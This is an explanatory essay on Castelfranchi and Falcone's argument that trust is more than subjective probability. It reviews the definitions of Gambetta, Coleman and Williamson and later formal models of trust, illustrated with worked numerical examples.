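# Castelfranchi and Falcone's argument that trust is more than subjective probability

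## What does it mean to say that trust is a subjective probability?

In much of economics and game theory, trusting someone means estimating that they are likely enough to do what one needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) rejected this view in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They held that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals concerning the other person and the circumstances, and that people merely derive the probability from it.

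Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists then at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, presented their paper in January 2000, in the software agents track of the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, and it may have to rely on other programs, or on human sellers and contractors, to finish them. Its designers therefore need some way for the program to represent trust, and a probability is an obvious candidate. The dispute is older than this application, though, and mostly concerns people. The paper attacks definitions by the sociologists Diego Gambetta and James Coleman. The economist Oliver Williamson had already argued that such definitions make the word "trust" superfluous in the analysis of commerce.

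### Estimates and payoffs

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely a particular person thinks an event is. Two people with different information may give different numbers for the same event without either making a mistake.

Suppose a traveller has a train to catch and a friend offers to drive her to the station. A taxi would cost £15 and would certainly come. If the friend turns up, she saves the £15. If he does not, she misses the train, takes the taxi anyway and buys a new ticket for £60. She thinks the probability that he will turn up is 0.9. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Compared with taking the taxi, accepting the lift is worth 0.9 × £15 − 0.1 × £60, or £7.50, so she should accept. At a probability of 0.8, the expected saving and the expected loss are both £12,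 and below that she should call the taxi.

The example uses pounds in place of utility for convenience. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person. A traveller on her way to a funeral would consider missing her train far worse than losing the price of a ticket, so her break-even probability would be higher than 0.8. The calculation is the same however she arrived at 0.9, whether the friend is punctual but has an unreliable car or is forgetful but has a good one.

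In this example the traveller is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the friend is the trustee, the one she relies on. Castelfranchi and Falcone argued against the view that her trust is either the 0.9 alone or the 0.9 together with the payoffs.

### From a probability to a decision

The best-known definition of trust as a subjective probability alone comes from Gambetta (1988). He gave it in "Can We Trust Trust?", the concluding chapter of *Trust*, a collection he edited, with chapters by philosophers, economists, sociologists and anthropologists. He offered the definition as a summary of where he saw scholars converging. Furlong quotes it at length in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*.

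Gambetta wrote that trust is "a particular level of a subjective probability", namely the trustor's own judgment of how likely another person or group is to do a certain thing. Trust therefore comes in degrees, and distrust is the lower part of the same scale. Trust also concerns a particular action, so "she trusts the garage" is incomplete. She may trust the garage to mend the brakes but not to keep to its estimate.

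The trustor makes this assessment before he can monitor the action, or regardless of whether he could ever monitor it. Once the traveller sees her friend's car at the kerb, she has nothing left to estimate, so trust is no longer involved. The definition also requires that the other's action affect the trustor's own. If a person is 95% sure that a stranger in another city will go to work tomorrow, but nothing she does depends on it, she is not trusting the stranger.

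Gambetta held that when we say we trust someone, we imply that the probability of their doing something beneficial to us, or at least not harmful, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. When we call someone untrustworthy, we imply that the probability is low enough for us to refrain. A threshold thus turns a continuous probability into a yes-or-no judgment. The definition does not specify the threshold, which surely differs between lending an umbrella and lending a house.

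Coleman had already proposed a way to calculate whether to trust in his 1981–82 essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. He defined placing trust as putting resources at another person's disposal when the trustor will end up better off than before if the trustee proves trustworthy, and worse off if not. A rational person considers how much he may lose, how much he may gain and the chance of winning, just as he would when deciding whether to place a bet. Coleman added that "these and only these are the relevant elements."

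Let p be the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, G the possible gain and L the possible loss. Placing trust has a positive expected value when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, this is Coleman's rule:

trust if p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left side is the odds that the trustee will come through, and the right side is the ratio of the loss to the gain. Solving for p gives a threshold of L/(L + G). For the traveller, L/G is 60/15, or 4, so she needs odds better than 4 to 1, which correspond to the probability of 0.8 found above. The rule assumes that the trustor neither dislikes nor enjoys risk itself.

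Coleman's main example is a loan described in Joseph Wechsberg's book *The Merchant Bankers*. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the manager of the Norwegian department at Hambros, a merchant bank in London. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without a cash payment of £200,000. He needed the money within half an hour, or the ship would lie idle over the weekend and cost him at least £20,000. The manager sent a telex asking a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard, and within three minutes that bank confirmed that the yard could have the money. Nobody had signed anything, so Hambros was relying only on the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's belief that he was honest and able to do so.

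Here L is £200,000, and G is the value to Hambros of future business from the shipowner, which Coleman called "less precisely calculable". The £20,000 doesn't count towards G, because the shipowner saved it, not the bank. If the manager valued the future business at, say, £10,000, then L/G is 20, and p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.95. If he valued it at £20,000, p need only exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. With an estimate of 0.93, he should therefore refuse the loan in the first case and make it in the second, although his opinion of the shipowner is the same in both.

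The manager described such decisions in much the same way. Wechsberg quotes him as speaking of "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity", which was whether the loan would work out. In Coleman's view, merchant bankers put so much effort into gathering information because a trustor wants an estimate of p well above or below the break-even point, so as to be confident of deciding correctly. Sometimes the trustor needs information about L or G as well. In another of Coleman's cases, a farmer baled a stranger's hay before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the gasoline. He knew fairly well what he was giving up, an afternoon and some wear on his machine, but had only a vague idea of the help he might one day get in return.

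Gambetta treats trust as an estimate, which a person can hold without acting on it, while Coleman treats it as the act of placing the bet once the estimate is good enough for the stakes. This difference matters little to the dispute with Castelfranchi and Falcone, since in both accounts the trustor needs only a probability and a set of payoffs.

In game theory's Assurance Game, two strangers simultaneously decide whether to deal honestly or cheat. In Furlong's version, each receives 20 if both are honest and 10 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat receives 15 and the honest player 5. A player who believes the other will be honest with probability p expects 20p + 5(1 − p) from honesty and 15p + 10(1 − p) from cheating, so honesty is better when p is above 1/2. The economist Jean-Philippe Platteau, whose treatment Furlong follows, takes p as the measure of trust.

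### The appeal of a single number

The probability view has advantages that help to explain how it spread from economics into computing. It makes statements of trust more precise. "I trust him a good deal" is vague, whereas 0.9 is more than 0.8 and not enough for a loan that requires 0.95. It also allows trust to be measured without asking people to describe their feelings. If the most the traveller would pay for a slip of paper worth £10 if her friend turns up and nothing if he does not is £9, her subjective probability that he will turn up is 0.9, at least as long as the sums are small enough for her to value each pound equally. Finally, as Coleman's rule shows, the probability can be used directly in a decision, without a further theory of how a trusting person behaves.

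These advantages depend on a strong assumption, which Furlong calls Bayesian, that people can attach a subjective probability to any future event and that this one dimension captures every belief that bears on the decision. If so, a trustor's opinions about the other's honesty, skill or circumstances matter only through their effect on p. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, whom Furlong quotes, defended economists' indifference to such opinions on grounds of parsimony. He argued that if people always act as someone who calculates would, the calculating theory is the simpler account, and economists can disregard what goes on in people's minds, even if people believe they act for reasons that have nothing to do with calculation. This defence works only where the theory correctly predicts people's actions.

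Treating trust as a probability had a more practical attraction for anyone who wanted to program it into a machine. The computer scientist Steve Marsh, who was among the first to try, recalls in *Can We See It?* that he needed a form of trust that computers could use, that numbers seemed a good choice, and that Gambetta's definition supported that choice. He has since changed his mind and now writes that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion".

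### Williamson's conclusion

Williamson was a leading figure in transaction cost economics, which studies how firms and traders arrange their dealings to keep down the costs of gathering information, bargaining and enforcing agreements. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) objected to using the word "trust" for the result of the betting analysis, but not to the analysis itself.

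Williamson illustrates the argument with the shipowner's loan, which Cohen (2014) reconstructs in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*. Hambros made the loan because it knew more about the shipowner than anyone else in the chain did and had the best prospect of future business from him. Williamson argued that these facts explain the decision completely, so "invoking trust merely muddies the waters." He concluded that talk of trust in commercial exchange is "redundant at best and can be misleading".

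The charge of redundancy follows from the definitions. If "the banker trusted the shipowner" means only that the banker thought repayment likely enough given the stakes, then someone who already knows the probability and the stakes learns nothing from the sentence. The word "trust" is also misleading, because most people take it to imply some goodwill or loyalty that the definition leaves out. Williamson thought this did harm, and in a passage that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, he complained that such friendly vocabulary favours the cynics in business because only the innocent are deceived by it.

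Cohen objects that the loan example does not support Williamson's sentence about redundancy as it stands, because the sentence concerns exchanges for which the parties have devised cost-effective safeguards, and the loan had none. This flaw does not undermine the argument from the definitions, and Cohen shows that the argument covers more cases than Williamson applied it to. Suppose that the manager had no financial information and relied on a gut feeling. On Gambetta's and Coleman's definitions, his trust would still consist of a favourable expectation set against a risk, and the word "trust" would still be redundant.

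Williamson reserved trust for relations between family, friends and lovers, in which people do not monitor one another or keep a running account, and he called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". Outside those relations he applied his view strictly. Coleman gave the example of a schoolgirl who let a boy she hardly knew walk her home through a wood, where he assaulted her, and called it misplaced trust. Williamson replied that the girl had taken the risk because she "did not get the calculus right", or could not think of a polite refusal in time, and that the notion of trust does not help explain what happened.

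Castelfranchi and Falcone call this position eliminativism because it would eliminate trust from the theory of commerce instead of explaining it. They attribute Williamson's remarks to his 1985 book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, but the key sentences are in the 1993 article. The book could not have contained them, because Williamson was answering works that Gambetta and Coleman published in 1988 and 1990.

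Castelfranchi and Falcone accuse economics of arrogance and call Williamson "simply wrong", but they accept his inference. They write that if trust is simply subjective probability, the notion is redundant, useless and even misleading, and they repeat in their closing remarks that his proposal to drop the word is correct on this assumption. But they deny that trust is only subjective probability, so the case for dropping the word depends on whether trust can be reduced to it.

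## Why do Castelfranchi and Falcone reject the reduction?

Castelfranchi and Falcone first argue that game theory defines trust through too narrow a class of cases. One definition they criticize comes from the psychologist Morton Deutsch. In 1958 Deutsch defined trust in an event as an expectation that leads someone to act in a way that will hurt him more if the expectation is wrong than it will benefit him if it is right.

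In Coleman's terms, Deutsch requires the possible loss L to be greater than the possible gain G. The traveller who accepts a lift to the station meets this condition because she could lose £60 and gain £15. If a new ticket cost only £10, she would no longer be trusting her friend by Deutsch's definition, although she would still be relying on him to turn up at the same time. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the restriction arbitrary. They agree with Deutsch that a person needs more trust when the risk is greater. But Coleman's threshold, L/(L + G), rises smoothly with the loss, from 0.4 for the £10 ticket to 0.8 for the £60 one, with no jump at 0.5, where loss and gain are equal.

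Deutsch's condition is also hard to state without making it trivial. Any plan that fails wastes some time and effort, so if the trustor also counts the missed benefit as a loss, her losses always exceed the benefit and every action meets the condition. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that Deutsch meant cases in which failure does further damage, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who cooperates while the other defects does worst of all.

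The economist Michael Bacharach and Gambetta restrict the definition of trust by adding a condition about the trustee's motives. On their definition, a woman trusts a man to do something if she acts on the expectation that he will do it, both know that she will regret her choice if he does not, and her choice gives him a selfish reason not to do it. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that she makes herself vulnerable, but they deny that her choice must give him a selfish reason to let her down.

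Suppose two friends are carrying a wardrobe downstairs. Each relies on the other to keep hold of it, and either could get hurt if the other slips. But neither has a selfish reason to let go, because both want the wardrobe to arrive in one piece. Bacharach and Gambetta's definition implies that they are not trusting each other, which is surely wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that every joint plan involves trust, since each partner's success depends on what the other does. Being trusted may even give the trustee a reason to perform, because it gives him a chance to show his ability.

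Castelfranchi later extended the objection to the idea that trust always relies on reciprocity, with the trustor counting on the trustee to return a favour. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions offers nothing in exchange, and may be counting on the passer-by's kindness or on a norm of politeness.

These objections succeed against the two definitions, but they don't show that trust is more than a probability. Each friend could put a number on the chance that the other will drop the wardrobe, and Gambetta's 1988 definition doesn't require the trustee to have any reason to fail. Game theory also deals with more than conflicts, as Platteau's use of the Assurance Game shows. Isoni and Sugden (2019) offer a game-theoretic account that comes even closer to the wardrobe case. In a simple Trust Game, one player may entrust something to another, who then shares the proceeds or keeps them. Isoni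 and Sugden show that a theory in which people repay kindness with kindness cannot explain mutually beneficial trust in this game. They suggest instead that people want to play their part in mutually beneficial practices, as long as others play theirs.

### The grounds of an estimate

The arguments against Williamson matter more, because they apply to any theory in which trust is only a number. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust, unlike risk, concerns a person rather than an event. They take trust to consist mainly of beliefs about another person's abilities, motives and morals, and distrust to be suspicion of a person, not just a low estimate of probability. The contrast is less sharp than they make it, since Gambetta's probability also concerns another person's action. But someone can assign a probability to a person's action without having any opinion of the person. An insurance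 clerk may know that 2% of customers in Mr Smith's class make false claims, and set his premium accordingly, without having formed any view of him.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that a probability has grounds. They take Coleman's example of the schoolgirl who let a boy walk her home, and add an anxious father and a brother at the boy's school. The father, they say, would ask his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals rather than how probable it was that the boy would assault her, because he wants something on which to base an expectation. Coleman also stressed the importance of information, but they object that his theory cannot explain which information matters, for instance why the father should ignore the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car.

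A defender of the probability view can answer part of this, because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, does define relevance. Under the theorem, a fact raises the odds of an event if it is more common where the event occurs than where it does not. Suppose the father thinks a history of fighting is five times as common among boys who would commit an assault as among boys who would not. If he learns that this boy has such a history, he should multiply the odds of an assault by five. If red cars are equally common in both groups, learning that the boy drives one should not change the odds. But the father gets the figure of five from his own beliefs about what makes people violent. Bayes' theorem takes those beliefs as given, while Castelfranchi and Falcone want a theory of trust to describe them.

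Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that the theory offers too little to someone who wants to change the probability. Promises, contracts, norms, friendship and training can all make a trustee more reliable, but they write that in Williamson's framework a person can only touch wood. This is unfair to Williamson, whose field studies the safeguards that traders use to make one another more reliable. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that economists can account for anything that changes the trustee's rewards. They object that the economic account doesn't explain how learning about a norm gives someone a new goal, and that it has no place for ability. A training course can make an electrician more likely to wire a house correctly without changing his pay or his wishes. An economist could easily add a variable for skill, but the model would then contain a belief about the trustee's competence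 alongside one about his motives, which is much of what Castelfranchi and Falcone want.

Williamson, like Craswell, could appeal to parsimony. Castelfranchi and Falcone answer that a description is parsimonious only relative to a purpose. Williamson offered his analysis as the correct reading of cases from sociology, including the schoolgirl's walk home, when he could have claimed only that economists can do without the word "trust" for their own purposes. For someone who wants to explain persuasion, deception or reputation, they argue, a theory that omits the grounds of trust is empty rather than parsimonious. A swindler, for example, cannot directly change how likely his victim thinks he is to be honest. He wears a good suit and mentions a mutual friend because he has some idea of which beliefs will lead the victim to expect honesty.

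The charge does not fit Gambetta on deception, though. He and Bacharach wrote a study of it, "Trust in Signs", which Castelfranchi and Falcone cite as forthcoming. The sociologist Karen Cook summarises its argument in *Trust in Society*, the collection that contains it. The trustor's primary problem is whether she can trust this person to do a particular thing. She doesn't know his payoffs, so she looks for signs that he is trustworthy. Her secondary problem is whether to trust those signs, since a dishonest person has good reason to imitate them. Bacharach and Gambetta work out when false signs will occur and how common they will be using signalling theory, which studies when one person's behaviour gives reliable evidence of a hidden quality. They also discuss signs of identity, such as a shared home town or clan, which a trustor may go by if she believes that its members tend to be trustworthy.

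The father's questions fit this scheme well, so a game theorist can study what an estimate is based on. But the scheme is narrower than the one Castelfranchi and Falcone want, because it includes the trustor's uncertainty about the trustee's payoffs, and so about whether he will want to perform, but no similar uncertainty about whether he can.

### Evidence for trust, or part of it?

Even if every estimate has grounds of this kind, a defender of the reduction can reply that the grounds are evidence for the probability, not part of the trust. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of a stroke from his age and blood pressure, but that doesn't make the risk a structure of beliefs about blood pressure.

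Cohen sharpens this reply by separating what it is to trust from why someone trusts in a particular case. Researchers have traced trust to calculation, shared identity, institutions, emotion and a leap beyond the evidence, and often call these different kinds of trust, but Cohen treats them as different antecedents. On a definition like Gambetta's, all of them lead to calculative trust, as with the bank manager who goes by a gut feeling. Cohen applies the argument to an influential 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of what one expects that party to do. They presented vulnerability as their critical addition to Gambetta's definition, but Cohen thinks it makes no difference and that the word "trust" remains redundant.

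Cohen does not discuss Castelfranchi and Falcone, but his argument is also an objection to their view. If the father's beliefs about the boy's character are only antecedents of trust, adding more such beliefs does not justify using the word "trust". Castelfranchi and Falcone can answer with their definition of trust as the trustor's whole attitude to the trustee, including her goal and her evaluations of him and of the situation. Under this definition the beliefs are parts of trust, so Cohen's distinction does not apply to them.

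This counters the charge of redundancy. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, someone who already knows the probability and the stakes still learns from the word "trust" that the trustor thinks well of the trustee's ability and intentions. The goal adds less, since Gambetta and Coleman already required that the trustee's action matter to the trustor. But the definition does not make trust any less calculative. Cohen adopts Williamson's account of calculativeness, in which a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, takes worthwhile precautions, goes ahead only if she expects a net gain, and chooses the most profitable partner. Someone who trusts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense could do all of this, and the two men themselves describe the decision to trust as a bet.

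Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of trust is only a choice of words unless the beliefs it includes explain something that the probability and the payoffs cannot. A doctor could redefine "risk of a stroke" to include her beliefs about blood pressure without learning anything about strokes. The arguments about training and persuasion show that beliefs explain how an estimate changes. A defender of the probability view can accept that, but would find it much harder to accept Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that people facing the same probability and the same stakes may decide differently because of the beliefs behind the number.

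### Prediction and commitment

Many philosophers object instead that the probability view does not distinguish trust from mere reliance, and their objection also applies to Castelfranchi and Falcone. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* classifies Gambetta's account as a "risk-assessment view", on which we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low. Karen Jones, the philosopher who coined that label, is among those who raise this objection to such views. A person who relies on her alarm clock is disappointed if it breaks, but she may feel betrayed if a friend who promised to wake her doesn't bother. Annette Baier, whose work shaped the philosophical debate, held that trust differs from reliance in this respect.

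Cohen explains the difference by proposing that one person trusts another to do something when she relies on the other's commitment to do it. The commitment may be explicit, as when a friend promises to collect Cohen's sons from school, or implicit in a role, as when a taxi driver takes a passenger. Both kinds create an obligation, so the trustor has a moral complaint if the trustee fails without an excuse.

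Cohen distinguishes betting on a supplier from trusting it. A firm that does without a contract to save money is betting if it does so because it knows the supplier will make a large profit by delivering, and trusting if it does so because the supplier has given its word. An observer would see the same transaction in both cases. The firm may have calculative reasons for accepting the supplier's word, such as a good delivery record. Cohen can therefore agree with Williamson that calculative trust is a contradiction in terms and still find genuine trust in business. The bank's loan to the shipowner could be an example. Cohen points out that Williamson never worked out the bank's expected return, but assumed from the start that calculation would best explain the manager's decision.

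Katherine Hawley also uses commitment to distinguish trust from mere reliance, but unlike Cohen, she does not require the trustor to expect the commitment to influence the trustee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but this is not trust, because the person who brings them has made no commitment to provide them.

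The beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone's analysis requires do not distinguish trust from reliance. A burglar might rely on a householder to leave for work at eight. He believes that she is able to leave, intends to and will not change her mind, and his plan depends on it. He has the goal and the beliefs that their analysis requires. Yet he hardly trusts her to leave, and he could not complain of betrayal if she stayed at home with a cold, because she owes him nothing.

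The commitment account has its own difficulties. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, but the sailor trusted them to ignore it, since the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. If Kirton is right, the sailor had trusted them to break a commitment.

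### Later versions of the argument

Castelfranchi and Falcone have since broadened the definition they gave in 2000. In *Why We Need a Non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi (2006) described trust as a disposition and an evaluation as well as an expectation. In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) warned against reducing trust even to beliefs. They treat trust as layered. The trustor has an attitude to the trustee, decides to rely on him, acts on that decision and so enters into a social relation with him.

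Chapter 8 of the book returns to economic reductionism and Williamson, and adds objections to reducing trust to probability. One is that a customer can confidently predict that a service will be very bad, so trust must involve more than predictability. Gambetta can easily answer this, because he counts only actions that benefit the trustor or at least do her no harm. A stronger objection is that a single probability merges trust in a person with trust that something will happen. For example, a patient may have complete confidence in her surgeon but little confidence that the operation will succeed.

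The book also partly accounts for betrayal. Castelfranchi and Falcone recognise a stricter, "genuine" form of trust, in which the trustor relies on the trustee to adopt her goal and help her, and they discuss how she can come to feel entitled to what she expects. The burglar's reliance on the householder would not be genuine trust in this sense. But Castelfranchi and Falcone refuse to treat moral trust, the kind that can be betrayed, as the only true kind.

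They kept this position in *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science*, their chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), arguing that trust is not a single mental state, that it combines rationality with feeling, and that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. The last claim conflicts with Cohen's and Hawley's accounts. A ladder makes no commitments, so if a person can trust one, relying on a commitment is at most one kind of trust.

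## What is trust made of, and how do the parts combine?

Suppose a homeowner with a leaking roof is considering hiring a roofer to replace the broken tiles. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, she is the trustor X, he is the trustee Y, a dry attic is her goal g, and replacing the tiles is the action α that should achieve it. X trusts Y to do α for the sake of g. Only someone with goals and beliefs can trust in this sense, because a person without goals would have no reason to rely on anyone. If the homeowner counts on the roofer's work as a step in her own plan, she is delegating to him, and Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation.

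### Seven beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, had already described the mental ingredients of trust and proposed a way to measure it from them. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or people act in a shared environment.) In the paper of 2000 they list seven beliefs. In the homeowner's case these are:

1. Competence: the roofer is able to do the job and stop the leak.
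2. Disposition: he will actually do what she needs.
3. Dependence: she needs him, because she can't mend the roof herself, or she is at least better off relying on him than not.
4. Fulfilment: the attic will be dry, thanks to him.
5. Willingness: he has decided to do the job and intends to do it.
6. Persistence: he will not change his mind, for instance when someone offers him better-paid work.
7. Self-confidence: he knows that he can do it.

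These beliefs overlap. Disposition is the general belief that the trustee will perform, and when the trustee is a person, it amounts to willingness and persistence. Fulfilment is the belief that the result will come about, which someone can hold without trusting anyone to produce it. The homeowner, for example, might expect a dry attic because the forecast is for drought.

Dependence is harder to fit into an account of trust. In its weaker form, it is the belief that relying on the roofer is better than not relying on him, which is close to the conclusion Coleman's rule is meant to produce. If trust is supposed to explain the decision to rely on someone, counting this belief as part of trust assumes much of what needs explaining.

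Castelfranchi and Falcone include self-confidence because it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself. But a homeowner who has watched a nervous apprentice lay tiles may know that he is good at it even if he doubts it himself. The apprentice's doubts matter mainly because they could weaken his willingness to take the job or his persistence in finishing it.

### Internal and external trust

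Internal trust is trust in the trustee's own ability and willingness. It includes competence, disposition, willingness, persistence and self-confidence. External trust is trust that he will have the opportunity and resources to act, and that nothing will interfere. Fulfilment depends on both kinds of trust, while dependence concerns the trustor's alternatives.

None of the seven beliefs is specifically about the circumstances, so Castelfranchi and Falcone add an evaluation of opportunities and obstacles. The homeowner must consider whether there will be a dry week and whether the merchant has the right tiles in stock. But her internal trust includes her belief that the roofer would notice a dry morning and make good use of it, because that belief concerns his ability to exploit an opportunity.

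The two kinds of trust can partly make up for each other. In a safe environment the trustor needs less trust in the trustee, and if she trusts him strongly she can accept a riskier environment with less monitoring. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to the common description of this as replacing trust with contracts or surveillance. In their view, a customer who relies on a contract still trusts, but part of her trust is in something external to the trustee.

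### Multiplying the parts

Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust from how credible the trustor finds each belief:

degree of trust = credibility of opportunity × credibility of ability × credibility that Y will do it

The last term is the credibility of Y's intention multiplied by the credibility of his persistence. Suppose the homeowner assigns a credibility of 0.8 to the roofer's opportunity, 0.9 to his ability, 0.9 to his intention and 0.8 to his persistence. Her degree of trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.52, which is lower than any of the four values.

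Multiplying the terms makes sense at the extremes, because if she is sure that the roofer can't lay tiles, her trust should be zero, however eager he is. The formula has no separate terms for dependence, fulfilment or self-confidence. The product is roughly an estimate of fulfilment, and dependence matters when she compares the roofer with her alternatives. The formula also leaves out the importance of the goal, although Castelfranchi and Falcone say that it counts in the decision.

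Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the credibilities are independent of one another, and this assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose 80 of 100 roofers are able to do the job and 80 would finish it. If ability and persistence are unrelated, about 64 roofers will have both, as the formula implies. The number is 80 if the same roofers have both qualities, and 60 if the 20 who lack ability are all different from the 20 who lack persistence. Two beliefs held at 0.8 are therefore compatible with any joint probability from 0.6 to 0.8. With the homeowner's four numbers, the range is from 0.4 to 0.8.

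A range this wide can change her decision. If she stands to lose twice as much as she could gain, Coleman's threshold is about 0.67. She should then refuse at 0.52, but hire the roofer if the parts are correlated strongly enough to raise the probability to 0.7. They may well be, since a roofer who lacks the skill for the job is more likely to give up. The correlation could also be negative, because the best roofers get the most offers of other work and may leave the job for one.

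Castelfranchi and Falcone give a reason to doubt independence. Just before presenting the formula, they write that internal and external trust influence each other, and that someone who trusts a person's powers also trusts him to create opportunities and deal with problems. The homeowner could avoid assuming independence by estimating how likely the roofer is to persist given that he is able, has the opportunity and intends to do the work. If she estimates the other terms conditionally too, multiplying them all gives the correct joint probability. But her estimate of his persistence would then include a judgment about his ability, so the terms would no longer measure separate beliefs.

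### A probability in factors

The repaired formula still has a more basic problem. The product is a number between 0 and 1, and if the credibilities are subjective probabilities, it is just the homeowner's probability that the roofer will have the chance to do the work, be able to do it and see it through. Gambetta could accept this. Castelfranchi and Falcone even write that the overall probability of success "should be decomposed" into the probability that the trustee performs well and the probability that conditions are favourable.

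Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of credibility offers a possible answer, because it includes both the subjective probability of a fact and trust in the belief itself. The homeowner might put the probability that the roofer is able at 0.9 after inspecting ten of his roofs, or on a hunch. If both beliefs enter the formula as 0.9, it treats them the same. If she lowers the hunch to 0.7, the number is no longer just her probability that he is able, and they give no rule for how much to lower it. Their formula is therefore either a calculation of probability or incomplete.

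Castelfranchi and Falcone answer the general objection by repeating that the trustor derives the probability from her beliefs, but in doing so they concede that the degree of trust is a probability or something very like one. The formula also can't support their claim that the same total may lead to different decisions. An opportunity of 0.6 and an ability of 0.9 give the same product as an opportunity of 0.9 and an ability of 0.6. If the homeowner treats these cases differently, she must be using the separate beliefs or some further rule, such as a limit on acceptable damage.

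### Where the beliefs come from

The paper's subtitle is "Mental Components and Sources of Trust", and Castelfranchi and Falcone say in the introduction that they will present a model of the sources. They list observation, reasoning, social stereotypes, communication, reputation and signs, and they reject the idea that trust grows only from a person's own past dealings with the trustee. But they hardly develop this in the rest of the paper. They do distinguish beliefs that rest on evidence from "faith", and they allow in a footnote that repeated experience can justify trust even if the trustor doesn't know why the trustee behaves as he does.

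In 2003 they and Giovanni Pezzulo supplied part of the missing account in a paper using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. They applied the theory to sources of information, treating a source as another trustee with its own competence and motivation. If a neighbour recommends the roofer, the homeowner's belief in the roofer's skill depends partly on whether the neighbour can recognise good work and has any reason to exaggerate.

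Sapienza and Falcone, in *A Bayesian Computational Model for Trust on Information Sources*, later developed this approach with Bayes' theorem in place of fuzzy logic. They score a source by a weighted average of the trustor's direct experience of it, its reputation or other people's recommendations, and what she knows about the category it belongs to. They multiply the result by how certain the source seems and by how sure she is that the information came from it. The less she trusts a source, the more the model shifts the source's report towards equal probabilities for every outcome.

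In their example, a person asks three sources which of five kinds of weather to expect. The first, which she trusts completely, gives heavy rain a probability of 60%. The second gives the same forecast, but she trusts it only at 0.7, so the model reduces its 60% to 48%. Together they bring her probability of heavy rain to about 85%. The third gives 76% to a cloudy day, but because she trusts it only at 0.3, her probability of heavy rain falls only to about 81%.

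Sapienza and Falcone call a source's competence and willingness "relatively independent", but they merge them into a single number for simplicity. Merging them loses the kind of information that Castelfranchi and Falcone accused economists of discarding. The model ignores a source with zero trust whether it is ignorant or dishonest, even though a forecaster who always lies about rain is very informative to anyone who knows he lies.

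### Versions in logic

*Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues including Castelfranchi, combines the parts without multiplying them. It restates the theory in modal logic, which adds expressions such as "X believes that" and "after Y does α" to ordinary logic. On its definition, X trusts Y to do α for g if X has the goal g and believes that Y can do α, that Y's doing α will achieve g, and that Y intends to do it. Each condition either holds or doesn't, so the definition contains no probability that trust could be equivalent to. But this also means the homeowner can't trust one roofer slightly more than another. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, 2009) allows some differences of degree by distinguishing plausible from certain belief and adding a concept of comparative trust.

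Herzig and colleagues also distinguish trust that someone will act here and now from a standing, dispositional trust. For example, a homeowner whose roof is sound may trust a roofer to mend it if it ever leaks and she pays him. Once she wants the repair and believes that the conditions for his ability, success and intention hold, it follows logically that she trusts him to act here and now.

Castelfranchi and Falcone classify ability as internal trust, whereas Herzig and colleagues associate capability with external trust. In Herzig and colleagues' logic, being capable of an action means being able to carry it out, so a skilled roofer who is ill in bed isn't capable of mending a roof. Whether ability belongs to internal or external trust therefore depends on whether it means skill or the practical possibility of using that skill.

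Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, kept the components of trust but also used probabilities. They wanted a formal way to judge how far people should rely on machines such as driverless cars and home-help robots. Their logic expresses competence trust and disposition trust separately, each with its own probability bound, so a user could require 0.95 for competence but only 0.7 for disposition. They also define strong and weak dependence, but leave out fulfilment.

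To test whether competence trust reaches a required level, they calculate the probability that the task gets done if the trustee adopts the most favourable intention he could. For disposition trust, they use the least favourable intention he might actually form. Since the trustor may not know which situation she is in, they average over the possible situations, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.

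One of their examples is a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns their combined $15 into $40 and can then either share it equally or keep it all. Once she has invested, competence trust in his sharing is 1, because he is able to share. If he might intend to keep the money, disposition trust is 0. The logic doesn't multiply these figures, so they don't have to be independent.

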